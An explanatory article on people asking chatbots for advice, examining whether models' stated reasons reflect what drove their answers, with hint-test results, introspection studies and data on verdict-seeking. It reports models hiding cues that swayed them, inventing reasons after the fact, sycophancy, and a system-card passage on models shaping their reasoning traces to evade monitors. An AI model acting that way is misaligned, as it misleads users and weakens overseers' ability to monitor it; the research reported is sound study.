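# Using language models for personal advice and workplace decisions: how people rely on them, and whether their stated reasons can be trusted

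## What a model's stated reasons are and how they can mislead

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People use them to draft letters and write software, and also to help decide whether to leave a partner, which applicant to interview, or how long to allow for a project. The chatbot usually gives reasons with its answer. People easily confuse three questions about such an answer: whether the advice was good, whether the stated reasons were the ones that produced it, and whether reading those reasons helped the person who asked.

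Suppose someone pastes an offer letter into a chatbot and asks, "Should I accept this job offer?" The job is at a logistics firm with forty staff, pays 15% more than the person earns now, and adds fifty minutes to their daily commute. The person also mentions that they're already pretty excited. The model recommends accepting and gives three reasons: the pay is higher, the role includes managing a small team, and smaller firms promote people faster.

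### Where users meet reasons

A stated reason is anything a model writes about why it gave an answer or took an action. The three reasons for taking the job are the most familiar kind, since they are part of the answer.

Before they answer, many current models also write a longer text called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, in which they restate the problem, try approaches and drop some of them. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) says that traces "really are just text", which the model has learned to write into a scratchpad before its final answer. Users of the big commercial models rarely see the raw trace. Anthropic states in *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, that no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model. Developers can get a reasoning summary, a shortened version that a different model writes, but on the newer models they must ask for it. OpenAI also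 withholds the raw trace and supplies a summary on request. Someone who opens a "thinking" panel above the job advice is therefore probably reading a summary that omits parts of the trace.

A model also gives reasons when the user asks, "Why did you say that?" It writes this explanation after it has already answered, and what it can draw on depends on the product. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 do not receive their reasoning from earlier turns when they write the next reply, while the GPT-5.6 models do. Anthropic says its recent models keep their earlier reasoning in view, while many of its older ones lose it. When that reasoning is gone, the model bases its explanation of its job advice on the same conversation the user can see.

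### How a model comes to write a reason

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each one, it uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts this work at billions of computations per word. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. This loop has no separate procedure for giving reasons, so the model produces "because smaller firms promote people faster" in the same way as "You should accept", as a continuation that fits the text before it.

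*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that when a model is asked to explain an answer, it just runs again. A grounded explanation would have to draw on facts about the run that produced the answer, such as the internal activations or the training data involved. If the model has no access to those facts while it writes, its explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and the reasons in a single request does not solve this problem. The request for reasons may change the answer, perhaps for the better, but the part that reads as an explanation still has no special connection to the calculation that produced the answer.

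Sarkar gives good grounds to think that a stated reason need not be true, but weaker grounds to think that stated reasons are always false, and the paper's title goes a little further than its argument. The pay figure in the offer letter can make the model more likely both to recommend accepting and to write "the pay is higher". The stated reason is then a real influence on the recommendation, even if the model did not introspect. Stated reasons also carry some information, since Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that they help other models predict how the explaining model will behave.

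A model's stated reasons can also be wrong about simple things. Anthropic's researchers traced what happens inside Claude when it adds 36 and 59. They found several calculations running in parallel, including one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit, which together give 95. But when asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do sums without that guide. Something similar plausibly holds for job advice. People often write about why they took a job, and they constantly mention pay and promotion. A model that has learned to imitate these explanations can write a sensible list of reasons regardless of what led to its answer.

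A model may also settle on a conclusion before it writes the reasons for it. When Claude continued a rhyming couplet, the same researchers found that "rabbit" was active inside the model as the planned last word before it began the line. When they suppressed that concept, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. Writing a couplet is very different from giving career advice, but the finding means that when a reply lists three reasons and then concludes "so I would accept", the model could have chosen that conclusion before writing the first reason. When given a hard maths problem with a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards, writing steps that led to the hinted answer.

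### Faithful and plausible

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on the explanations models give of their own output, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation appears, or how well it matches human reasoning. It defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying decision process.

Plausibility is fairly easy to measure by asking readers. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can observe the whole decision process. Anthropic's tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, and in 2025 a researcher needed hours to interpret the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Under a narrower, more usable definition, a stated reason is faithful if it names the factors that changed the answer. A user can then run a counterfactual test by changing one detail of the request and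 asking again to see whether the answer changes. If the model switches to "decline" when the remark about being excited is removed, the remark was probably a factor, and a list of reasons that omits it is unfaithful to that extent. One repetition is weak evidence, though, because the same request can produce different answers on different runs.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning traces in terms of the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. Reasoning is faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the trace (P → C → A), and unfaithful when the prompt also influences the answer directly (P → A). The trace may then look sensible and even agree with the answer while the model answers directly from the prompt. In the job example, the trace might sensibly compare salary with commuting time while the cheerful tone of the message directly influences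 the verdict.

A reason can be faithful without being plausible. "I recommend accepting because you sounded excited" might describe exactly how the model reached its recommendation, but it would persuade nobody. If the user's excitement did lead to the recommendation, the list about pay, team and promotion is plausible but not faithful.

Neither property guarantees a correct answer. Suppose the model misreads the 15% raise as 50% and writes that a 50% raise justifies the commute. The reason is faithful and the advice may be bad, but the user can catch the mistake because the model has written it out. By contrast, Claude got its sum right but gave a false account of the method when it said it carried the 1.

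Models are good at giving plausible reasons, but no one has shown that they are nearly as good at giving faithful ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues attribute this partly to training that favours coherent and helpful replies, and partly to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the facts support. They also point out that plausibility depends on the reader. A patient may be convinced by a technical explanation that a doctor can see is flawed, and a job applicant may accept a remark about a non-compete clause that would alarm an employment lawyer.

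### Three failures in the job example

A model can give a convincing reason for a wrong answer. "Smaller firms promote people faster" sounds like common knowledge, but this firm has one layer of managers, and none of them is about to leave. The advice is bad for this person, and the reason makes that harder to notice. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was incorrect. A more faithful account of the model's workings would not necessarily help here, because the user lacks a fact about the firm.

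Now suppose that the job is a good one and all three reasons are true, but the user's excitement swayed the model's answer and the model didn't say so. The user accepts the job and is happy. The harm comes later, when they describe a much worse offer with the same enthusiasm and trust the answer because they believe the model judged the last offer on its merits. Checking the stated reasons the first time would not have warned them, because those reasons were true. Only a counterfactual test might reveal that their excitement had affected the answer.

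A model may invent a reason after giving its answer. Suppose a user asks, "Why did you put promotion ahead of the commute?" and the model replies that it gave more weight to long-term growth because the user is early in their career. Perhaps no such weighing took place. The user assumed the model had ranked the two, and a reply that supplies a ranking is a natural continuation. Sarkar recalls a real case in which New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had tried to check a decision by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that it appeared in legal databases. The lawyer asked about a fact rather than a motive, but in both cases the question only produced more output, with no independent check on either answer.

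### Why the reason matters more in advice than in arithmetic

Claude's false account of its addition does little harm, because anyone can check that 36 and 59 make 95. Advice about a job offer can't be checked this way. Even a year later, the person who accepted knows only how one of the two choices turned out, and a bad year can follow a good decision. Similarly, a manager who asks a model which applicants to interview never sees the work of the people who were left out. Users therefore have to judge such advice largely by the reasons the model gives.

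This also makes it harder to tell when someone has leaned on a model too much. Reliance means acting on a model's output or adopting its judgment as one's own. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. A person with little trust in a chatbot may still follow its suggestion to save time. Over-reliance means accepting an output that is wrong or that the user had grounds to reject. When a programmer accepts code with a security hole, a tester can find the hole. Ibrahim and colleagues note that life choices and ethical judgments have no clear benchmark, so over-reliance is harder to detect there and may matter more. In such cases, it has to be judged mainly by whether the user had grounds to reject the output. Someone who knew that the logistics firm hardly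 ever promotes anyone, but was still persuaded by the promotion argument, over-relied on the model even if the job turned out well. People can also rely on a model too little, since a user who dismisses every suggestion will reject some good ones.

Sarkar and Herrewijnen and colleagues make similar proposals to treat a model's reasons as arguments to weigh, not as reports of what happened inside it. Sarkar would have a chatbot respond to "why?" with a disclaimer that it cannot explain its own behaviour, followed by arguments for and against its answer. This seems right but incomplete. "The pay is 15% higher" is true or false whatever led the model to write it, and a user who weighs the reasons this way may well find that the promotion claim does not fit this firm.

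But readers cannot weigh an argument that the model leaves out, so the proposal does little about undisclosed causes. Herrewijnen and colleagues seem to recognize this difficulty, since they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". That statement is hard to reconcile with their advice to stop reading explanations as faithful accounts. Their position paper reports no experiments of its own and does not resolve the tension.

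### Human advisers misreport their reasons too

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a classic psychology paper, opens with everyday questions about motives, such as "Why did you take that job?", and argues that people often cannot tell. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but no one gave its position as a reason, and when asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

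Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation judge what would be a likely cause of such a choice, rather than remembering how they chose. The knit of a stocking seems a likelier cause than its place on a table. In several studies, people who had only read a description of the experiment predicted much the same causes as the participants reported, which suggests that the participants were not drawing on private knowledge. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 is closely similar, since it also comes from a common stock of explanations. The theory predicts that people will be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. If models behave similarly, which is a guess, they will tend to mention the salary when it affected their advice but leave out the user's tone when that did.

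The 1977 evidence has limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson state themselves. Some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and the studies do not show that people could never report such influences accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article about the stockings study, objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. That may well be a good defence of introspection, but it is less useful to someone taking advice, who wants to know about the causes, such as whether the recommendation would have been different if the message had sounded less cheerful.

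So models should not be held to a standard of self-knowledge that human advisers do not meet, and a false reason need not be a lie. But a false reason is still just as risky to act on. People usually have some idea of a friend's leanings and can allow for them, which is harder with a chatbot. One model also advises millions of people rather than a handful, so an influence missing from its stated reasons can affect the advice they all get. However, a user can check a model's advice by opening a fresh conversation, describing the same offer in a flat tone and comparing the two answers. This doesn't work with a friend, who will remember how excited the user was the first time.

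## Tests of whether stated reasons match what drove the answer

A user who deletes the remark about being excited and asks about the job again is running a small version of a hint test, an experiment that researchers have run on language models many thousands of times. The test measures how often a model's stated reasons leave out something that changed its answer, and it doesn't require examining the computation inside the model.

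### How the hint test works

Suppose a researcher asks a model "Which planet has the shortest day?", with Mercury, Jupiter, Earth and Mars as options A to D, and the model correctly picks B, Jupiter. The researcher then asks again in a new conversation and adds a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor of astronomy believes the answer is D. If the model now picks D, the cue very probably caused the switch, because nothing else in the request has changed. The researcher then reads the model's reasons. The model has disclosed the cue if it writes that it is deferring to the professor, but not if it writes only that it chose Mars because small planets spin faster.

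One question is weak evidence, so the researcher repeats the test with, say, 50. Suppose the model keeps its first answer on 35 of them, switches to the option the cue pointed to on 12, and switches to a different option on 3. The researcher counts only the 12, because only they are evidence that the cue changed the answer. If the model's stated reasons mention the cue in 3 of those 12, the disclosure rate is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%.

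In this example the model made an undisclosed switch on 9 of 50 questions (18%), so the result doesn't mean that three-quarters of its answers conceal something. The test gives no information about the model's reasons on the 38 questions that dropped out. On some of those, the cue may have made the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway, which a hint test can't detect.

### What the hint tests found

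The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023), which added biases to the prompts for a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the position of the answers in the worked examples followed a pattern, and in others a supposed expert suggested an answer. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, these features swayed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them.

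Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to models that write a long reasoning trace before answering. The researchers planted six kinds of cue in exam-style questions and gave them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. By Young's account, Claude disclosed the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left the cue out tended to be longer than traces that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence of candour. After reward training had led models to exploit such cues more often, they disclosed the cues less than 2% of the time.

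Young then ran the test on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. The text cues, which planted a wrong answer for each of 498 questions, caused 10,276 switches. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 69.7% of the traces from these switches disclosed the cue. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size. By these figures, about one in ten questions asked with a text cue ended in an undisclosed switch.

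DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the newer cues were blunter, that the model may have changed, and that the judge applied a broader definition of disclosure. These explanations are plausible, so the headline percentage from any single hint test deserves little weight. Comparisons within one test are more useful, though they also depend on the scoring. Young scored every switch in two ways. For the strict score, the judge decided whether the trace actually depended on the cue. For the looser score, a trace counted if it contained a telltale phrase such as "the professor believes", and only the remaining traces went to a panel of three other models.

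| Cue | What the model reads | Disclosed, strict score | Disclosed, looser score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | It chose this option in a previous conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key | A data tag that lists this option as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading system | The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
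| Unauthorised access | Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly every trace disclosed the professor's opinion by the looser score, but little more than half did by the strict one. The model probably often notes the opinion, works through the question as if independently, and reaches the same answer as the professor. A reader of such a trace would learn that the model had noticed the opinion, but would underestimate how much it affected the answer.

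The top two rows matter most for advice because they cover social cues that appear in real requests for advice, unlike a pasted answer key. People asking about a job offer write, for example, that their brother, who is an accountant, thinks they should take it, and a long conversation also contains the model's own earlier answer. Models disclosed these social cues least on the strict score.

Users also rarely see the raw trace. In Young's tests, a simple keyword count found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they have recognised, which seems too strong because a final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short and so leave out most things. Whatever the reason for the gap, someone who reads only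 the final answer will usually not learn about the cue.

Everyday disclosure may be lower than these rates for another reason. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful cues 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that pattern is general, tests that plant wrong answers will overstate how often models disclose influences that point to the right answer.

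### Comparing the reason with the computation

In hint tests, researchers infer what caused an answer by changing the input. Anthropic instead traced how Claude computed a sum and compared that with Claude's explanation, which wrongly described carrying the 1. A model's account of its method can therefore be wrong even when, as here, the prompt contains no planted cue and no hint at a preferred answer.

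The same researchers also found written steps that were accurate. When they asked Claude for the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning matched what they saw inside the model, including an intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no sign of. These are a handful of chosen examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, so they show that such mismatches happen but not how often.

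### Newer models and system cards

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that hint tests lose their value as models improve, because better models stop being swayed by the cues. Developers publish a document called a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. The paper quotes the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where Anthropic wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

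That looks premature, because planted cues still change some answers from 2026 commercial models, including Claude, although recent Claude models follow wrong cues less often than those Anthropic tested in early 2025. Limited access to the reasoning is a bigger obstacle, since a cue missing from a reasoning summary may have been absent from the full reasoning or lost in summarizing. No current figure for the most widely used chatbots is directly comparable to the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

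Recent system cards deal more with whether a model could hide its reasoning from people who monitor it than with whether its stated reasons match what drove its answer. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no section on faithfulness, but it has one on how well the model controls what it writes in its reasoning trace. The model was among the best Anthropic had tested at this, which the company calls "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's traces are less revealing than its predecessor's, mostly on tests where OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Neither result bears much on career advice, where the worry is that the model omits something without being told to.

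Reasoning traces are more informative about influences that take some work to use. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) extends an earlier experiment to eleven models. In the simple version, the planted answer sits in a data tag and the model can copy it. In the complex version, the model has to do a calculation to find out which letter the cue points to. The traces stay informative in the complex version because a model that needs the calculation tends to write it out. But a user's cheerful tone is much more like the simple cue, since it can sway a model without any written working.

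### Whether explanations help to predict answers

A hint test checks for omissions, so it can show that an explanation is unfaithful but not that it is faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead measures how much a model's explanation helps a reader predict its later decisions. If the stated reasons reflect how the model decides, reading them should improve those predictions.

The researchers took short profiles from seven public datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. A model might be given the profile of a married employee under 30 with an entry-level job, a low salary and no overtime, then judge whether she will soon leave the company and explain its answer. The researchers then picked another profile from the same data that differed in at most two details, such as an employee who does work overtime. A second model, the predictor, was given the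 first profile and the first model's answer, and guessed how the first model would judge the new employee, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers checked both guesses against the first model's actual judgment of the new profile.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

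If the predictor gets 70 of 100 guesses right without explanations and 80 with them, the explanations have cut its mistakes by a third, from 30 to 20.

Across 18 models and 7,000 altered questions, every model's explanations improved predictions. They corrected between 11% and 36.5% of the wrong predictions, depending on the model. This raised accuracy by a modest 4 to 11 percentage points.

Some of the improvement might come from reading any sensible explanation, so the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The substitutes did almost as well. For the leading GPT-5 models the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the Gemma 3 models from 35.0% to 33.2%. A model's own explanation did better in all five families compared, which the researchers take as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack.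 The results do point that way, but the advantage is small, since explanations from models with no inside knowledge gave about nine-tenths of the benefit.

Some explanations also did much worse than average. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. One such case was a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the same principle still required going straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

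Moral dilemmas were generally the weakest area, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. This is discouraging for people who ask a chatbot who was wrong in a quarrel, because that question is more like a moral dilemma than a diagnosis.

### Asking a model how much each factor counts

A model might leave a factor out of its reasons and still be able to report it when someone asks. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models. They first gave the models preferences that nobody could guess. They made up 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and for each one drew five random weights between −100 and +100, one for ceiling height, one for floor area and so on. An option's score is the weighted sum

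w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

where each x is the option's value on one attribute and each w is the weight on that attribute. Macbeth always takes the flat with the higher score. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per character and never showed them the weights. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense would not help.

The models then made fresh choices, from which the researchers calculated the weight each model actually gave to each attribute. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For the original versions of the two models, without the new preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so guesswork does not explain the result. After extra training on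 examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters that those examples had not covered. The same training improved the models' reports about preferences they already had, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

So models' reports can reveal quite a lot about what drives their choices, but a correlation of 0.54 is a weak basis for trusting any single report. Its square is 0.29, so the reported weights account for less than a third of the variation in the real ones. The best human result that Plunkett and colleagues cite is about 0.80. They also leave open whether the models introspect at all, since learning to choose like Macbeth might itself have taught the models to describe Macbeth correctly. The researchers also gave the models the list of five attributes, and did not test whether a model would detect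 the influence of something off the list, such as which flat came first.

### How both kinds of result can be right

In the logistics firm example, if the 15% raise and the user's excitement both affected the recommendation to accept the job, but the model mentions only the raise, its explanation will do well on one test and fail another. Someone who reads it will correctly predict that the model would advise against the same job with a 2% raise. But they will wrongly predict that the advice would stay the same if the user described the original offer in a neutral tone, because the explanation leaves out the effect of the user's excitement.

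Most of the disagreement between the two literatures comes from what the researchers change. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* varies ordinary facts of a case, such as age, salary or overtime, which any sensible explanation would mention. Hint tests vary something that should not affect the answer and keep only the cases where it did. A model that reliably mentions respectable factors and omits embarrassing ones would produce both sets of results. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts roughly the same pattern in people.

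Plunkett and colleagues tested what a model could report when asked, whereas hint tests score what it mentions unprompted. A user who wonders about a particular influence on an answer may therefore learn something by asking the model about it directly, though its reply would still need to be checked.

A person taking the advice can therefore use the stated reasons to predict fairly well how the recommendation would change if one of the named facts changed, but factors the model didn't mention may also have influenced it.

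### Trying it on an ordinary question

Anyone can run a rough counterfactual test on a chatbot in 15 minutes. Suppose a manager asks whether to launch a product in March or May, describes the state of the work, and mentions that the department head would prefer March. The model recommends March, and its stated reasons are that a competitor is launching in April and the remaining bugs are minor.

To find out whether the boss's preference affected the answer, the manager asks the same question without that remark. Each attempt needs a new conversation with any memory feature off, because the earlier version may otherwise still be in the model's context. Asking for a one-word choice before the reasons makes the answers easy to count. The manager should ask at least five times with the remark and five times without it.

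If the model picks March five times out of five with the remark and once out of five without it, the boss's preference probably influenced the answer. A split that uneven would occur only about one time in twenty if the remark made no difference. Four out of five against three out of five is too small a difference to show whether the remark mattered.

Advice can still be good when the test result is positive, because what the boss wants can be a good reason to launch in March. The problem is that the manager thought the model's second opinion was based on bugs and competitors, when it was also based on what the boss wanted.

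The test also works on reasons the model did give. The manager can delete the mention of the competitor and see whether the model still recommends March. If it does every time, the competitor was not necessary to the answer. It may still have contributed, because when two reasons are each strong enough on their own, removing only one doesn't change the answer. Removing both would show this, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of reasons.

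Random variation limits these tests more than it might seem. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes a calculation for an imaginary predictor that always knows a model's most common answer to each question. It would achieve only 78% of the possible gain for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, because the model doesn't always give that answer. For one of Google's Gemma models, the ceiling was 91%. A manager who tries twenty different changes should also expect about one to look important by luck alone, so it makes sense to rerun any comparison that gives a surprising result.

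The test also cannot reveal an influence that nobody thought to vary. The manager may check whether the boss and the competitor affected the answer, but not whether putting March before May in the question did. Researchers who look for undisclosed effects of race and gender in hiring advice know to change the applicant's name, but a manager with one shortlist and a deadline may not think of it. The method also requires the user to recreate the situation, which is seldom possible when the explanation to be checked is an agent's reason for deleting someone's files.

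## What people ask language models to decide for them

A manager deciding whether to launch a product in March or May can ask a chatbot to recommend a date, or can ask what tends to go wrong with early launches or what the best case for May is, and then choose the date alone. An undisclosed influence, such as the boss's preference, does more damage when the manager asks for a recommendation, because the conclusion itself is biased. If the same preference biases a list of considerations, the manager still has to weigh them and might notice that the case for May looks oddly weak.

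### Verdicts and help

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, classify personal requests around this difference. They compare chatbots with the oracle at Delphi. People who consulted an oracle had to frame a question and interpret an ambiguous reply, and the researchers argue that most of the benefit came from this effort. They cite experiments in which people's feelings about the result of a coin flip reflected what they had wanted all along. A chatbot's reply is immediate, specific and usually confident, so it leaves the person much less to work out.

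The classification covers four tasks, two about what the user believes and two about what the user does. In each, the user can ask the model for a verdict, which the researchers call oracle use, or for help reaching their own.

| Task | Asking for a verdict | Asking for help |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting people, including oneself | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
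| Judging right and wrong | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choosing an action | "What should my fitness goals be?" | "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Writing personal messages | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

Doubtful cases count as requests for help. For example, asking for "a good place to start" counts because the person hasn't asked for a single right answer. If someone writes only that they feel sad, they haven't asked for anything, so the message falls outside the classification, as do factual questions and requests for fiction, translation and ordinary business writing.

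The wording of a request is an imperfect guide to what a person wants. "Why do I keep procrastinating?" counts as asking for a verdict, while a request to list common reasons for procrastination counts as asking for help, but many people who ask the first question would be happy with the list. Asking for a verdict also isn't the same as over-reliance. Someone who lets a chatbot plan their evening loses very little, and someone who asks whether to quit their job may argue with the answer. Cheng and colleagues recorded what people asked, not whether they acted on the reply, and they take no position on which questions are reasonable to hand over.

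### How often people ask

Many frequent chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment on reliance on AI advisers, 45% asked chatbots for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. The 45% figure is probably lower for the general public, because 87% of the participants used chatbots for some purpose at least a few times a week.

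Heavy users interviewed in *Beyond Tools* (2025) asked models "Am I being too sensitive?", checked whether something was socially appropriate, and used models to help limit their spending. One had ChatGPT interpret her boyfriend's text messages and help her answer them. Participants liked getting guidance without the self-consciousness of asking a person.

Anthropic estimates that users seek personal guidance in about 6% of Claude conversations, but any such count depends on the categories used. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that personal use dominates in all four countries. When the researchers derived categories from the conversations themselves, they found religious questions and self-reflection, which OpenAI's standard list of topics had included under more general headings.

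Cheng and colleagues used three collections of messages. WildChat is a public archive of conversations with ChatGPT models from April 2023 to May 2024, from which they kept about 60,000 English prompts with something personal or subjective in them. ThoughtTrace contains 8,526 prompts that 1,058 people wrote in 2026. The third collection covers 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026 by 52 people, who ran their ChatGPT or Claude histories through a tool the researchers had built. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then assigned each message to one of the eight cells in the table or to none.

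Only 18% of the WildChat prompts, 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts and 22% of the donated messages fit any of the table's categories of personal request.

In both public collections, over 90% of requests about beliefs, such as what a text message meant or who was in the wrong, sought a verdict. Requests about actions split roughly evenly, with verdicts making up 44% and 45% of requests about what to do and 56% and 52% of requests for help with a message. People deciding what to do often asked for options instead. The demand for verdicts about who was in the wrong is unfortunate, because models' explanations were least helpful for predicting their later judgments when the question was a moral dilemma.

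### Whether verdict-seeking is growing

Over time, the donors increasingly asked for verdicts rather than help. The researchers compared each person's earlier and later messages, so the arrival of new users cannot explain the trend. The odds that a personal request sought a verdict rose by a factor of 1.40 a year (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.63). If half of someone's personal requests sought a verdict at first, 58% would do so after one year and about 66% after two. Requests to interpret a person or situation grew fastest, with their odds rising by a factor of 1.76 a year. The odds of a request for a decision rose by a factor of 1.24, while the odds of a request for options fell by about a fifth.

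Requests for verdicts stayed flat as a share of everything the donors typed. The share changed by an estimated factor of 1.09 a year, which is small enough to be due to chance. The donors' chatbot use was roughly doubling every year, and their requests for verdicts grew at about the same rate.

A decline in requests for ready-made personal messages held down the share of messages seeking a verdict. The odds of such a request almost halved each year. If the researchers exclude writing requests, the odds that a message seeks a verdict rise by a factor of 1.30 a year. Whether verdicts take up a growing part of the donors' chatbot use therefore depends on whether "write her a text" is counted with "should I leave her?". Cheng and colleagues concede that asking a model to write a message does not in itself treat it as an oracle. This favours the count without writing requests, though they report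 that count only as a check on their main result.

WildChat offers weaker evidence of a rise in verdict-seeking requests. Their overall share did not change significantly over the dataset's 14 months, either among personal requests or among all prompts. The first version of the paper claimed a rise in the public data, but the current version withdraws that claim for the overall share. Requests to interpret and requests to judge both became more common relative to other personal requests, but the increases were barely statistically significant, and the increase in requests to judge was no longer significant when the researchers gave every user equal weight. As before, excluding writing requests produces a clear rise in the verdict-seeking share of personal requests.

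### How much the donors' figures can bear

The 52 donors are an unusual group. On Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, 932 people began the survey. Only 139 qualified, because the researchers wanted people who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had more than 50 conversations. Of those, 52 came back and finished. They all lived in the United States and were willing to run their chat histories through the researchers' software.

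This selection could produce part of the trend on its own. A person who asked a chatbot for verdicts, got a terrible one and stopped would not have qualified as a regular personal user. The donors are people whose habit lasted or grew, and comparing each donor with their earlier self doesn't correct for the missing people who quit. The early data are also thin, with 82 messages from three people in the first three months, compared with 23,714 messages from all 52 donors in the most recent period.

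Two expert annotators independently labelled 219 messages, and the classifier, Gemini, matched their labels 72% and 74% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with Gemini, so the difficulty of the task explains much of the disagreement.

Gemini did worst at identifying requests for interpretation, the category that grew fastest. It put 30 of the 219 messages in that category, and one annotator agreed with 9 of the labels and the other with 14. Many of the rest sought a different kind of verdict, such as "Do you think our relationship will be better", which both annotators labeled a request for a judgment. But the annotators labeled 12 and 9 of the 30, respectively, as not seeking a verdict at all. The researchers think Gemini often labeled messages by their topic. If so, donors who began writing more about their relationships would have appeared to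 ask for more interpretations, even if they asked in the same way as before.

The finding that people want verdicts about beliefs is better supported. Of the 60 test messages that Gemini labelled as requests for verdicts about beliefs, one annotator moved none to the matching help categories and the other moved three.

### What the donors thought they were asking for

Before uploading anything, the donors ranked their uses of AI over the previous six months. Only 12 of the 52 correctly picked their most frequent use. When a verdict-seeking use was among a donor's three most common, they had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for help-seeking uses. As a group, they ranked asking AI to decide for them third, but it was the most common use in their messages.

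Some of this gap probably comes from the questionnaire. One of its help-seeking options, "Help me get more information to make a judgment", could describe much of what people do with chatbots, while the classifier's matching category is narrow and rare. Similarly, someone who once asked for an evening plan may not think of it as having AI "decide what I should do", though the classifier labels it that way. The donors clearly misjudged how the researchers would describe their habits, but it is less certain how far they misjudged the habits themselves.

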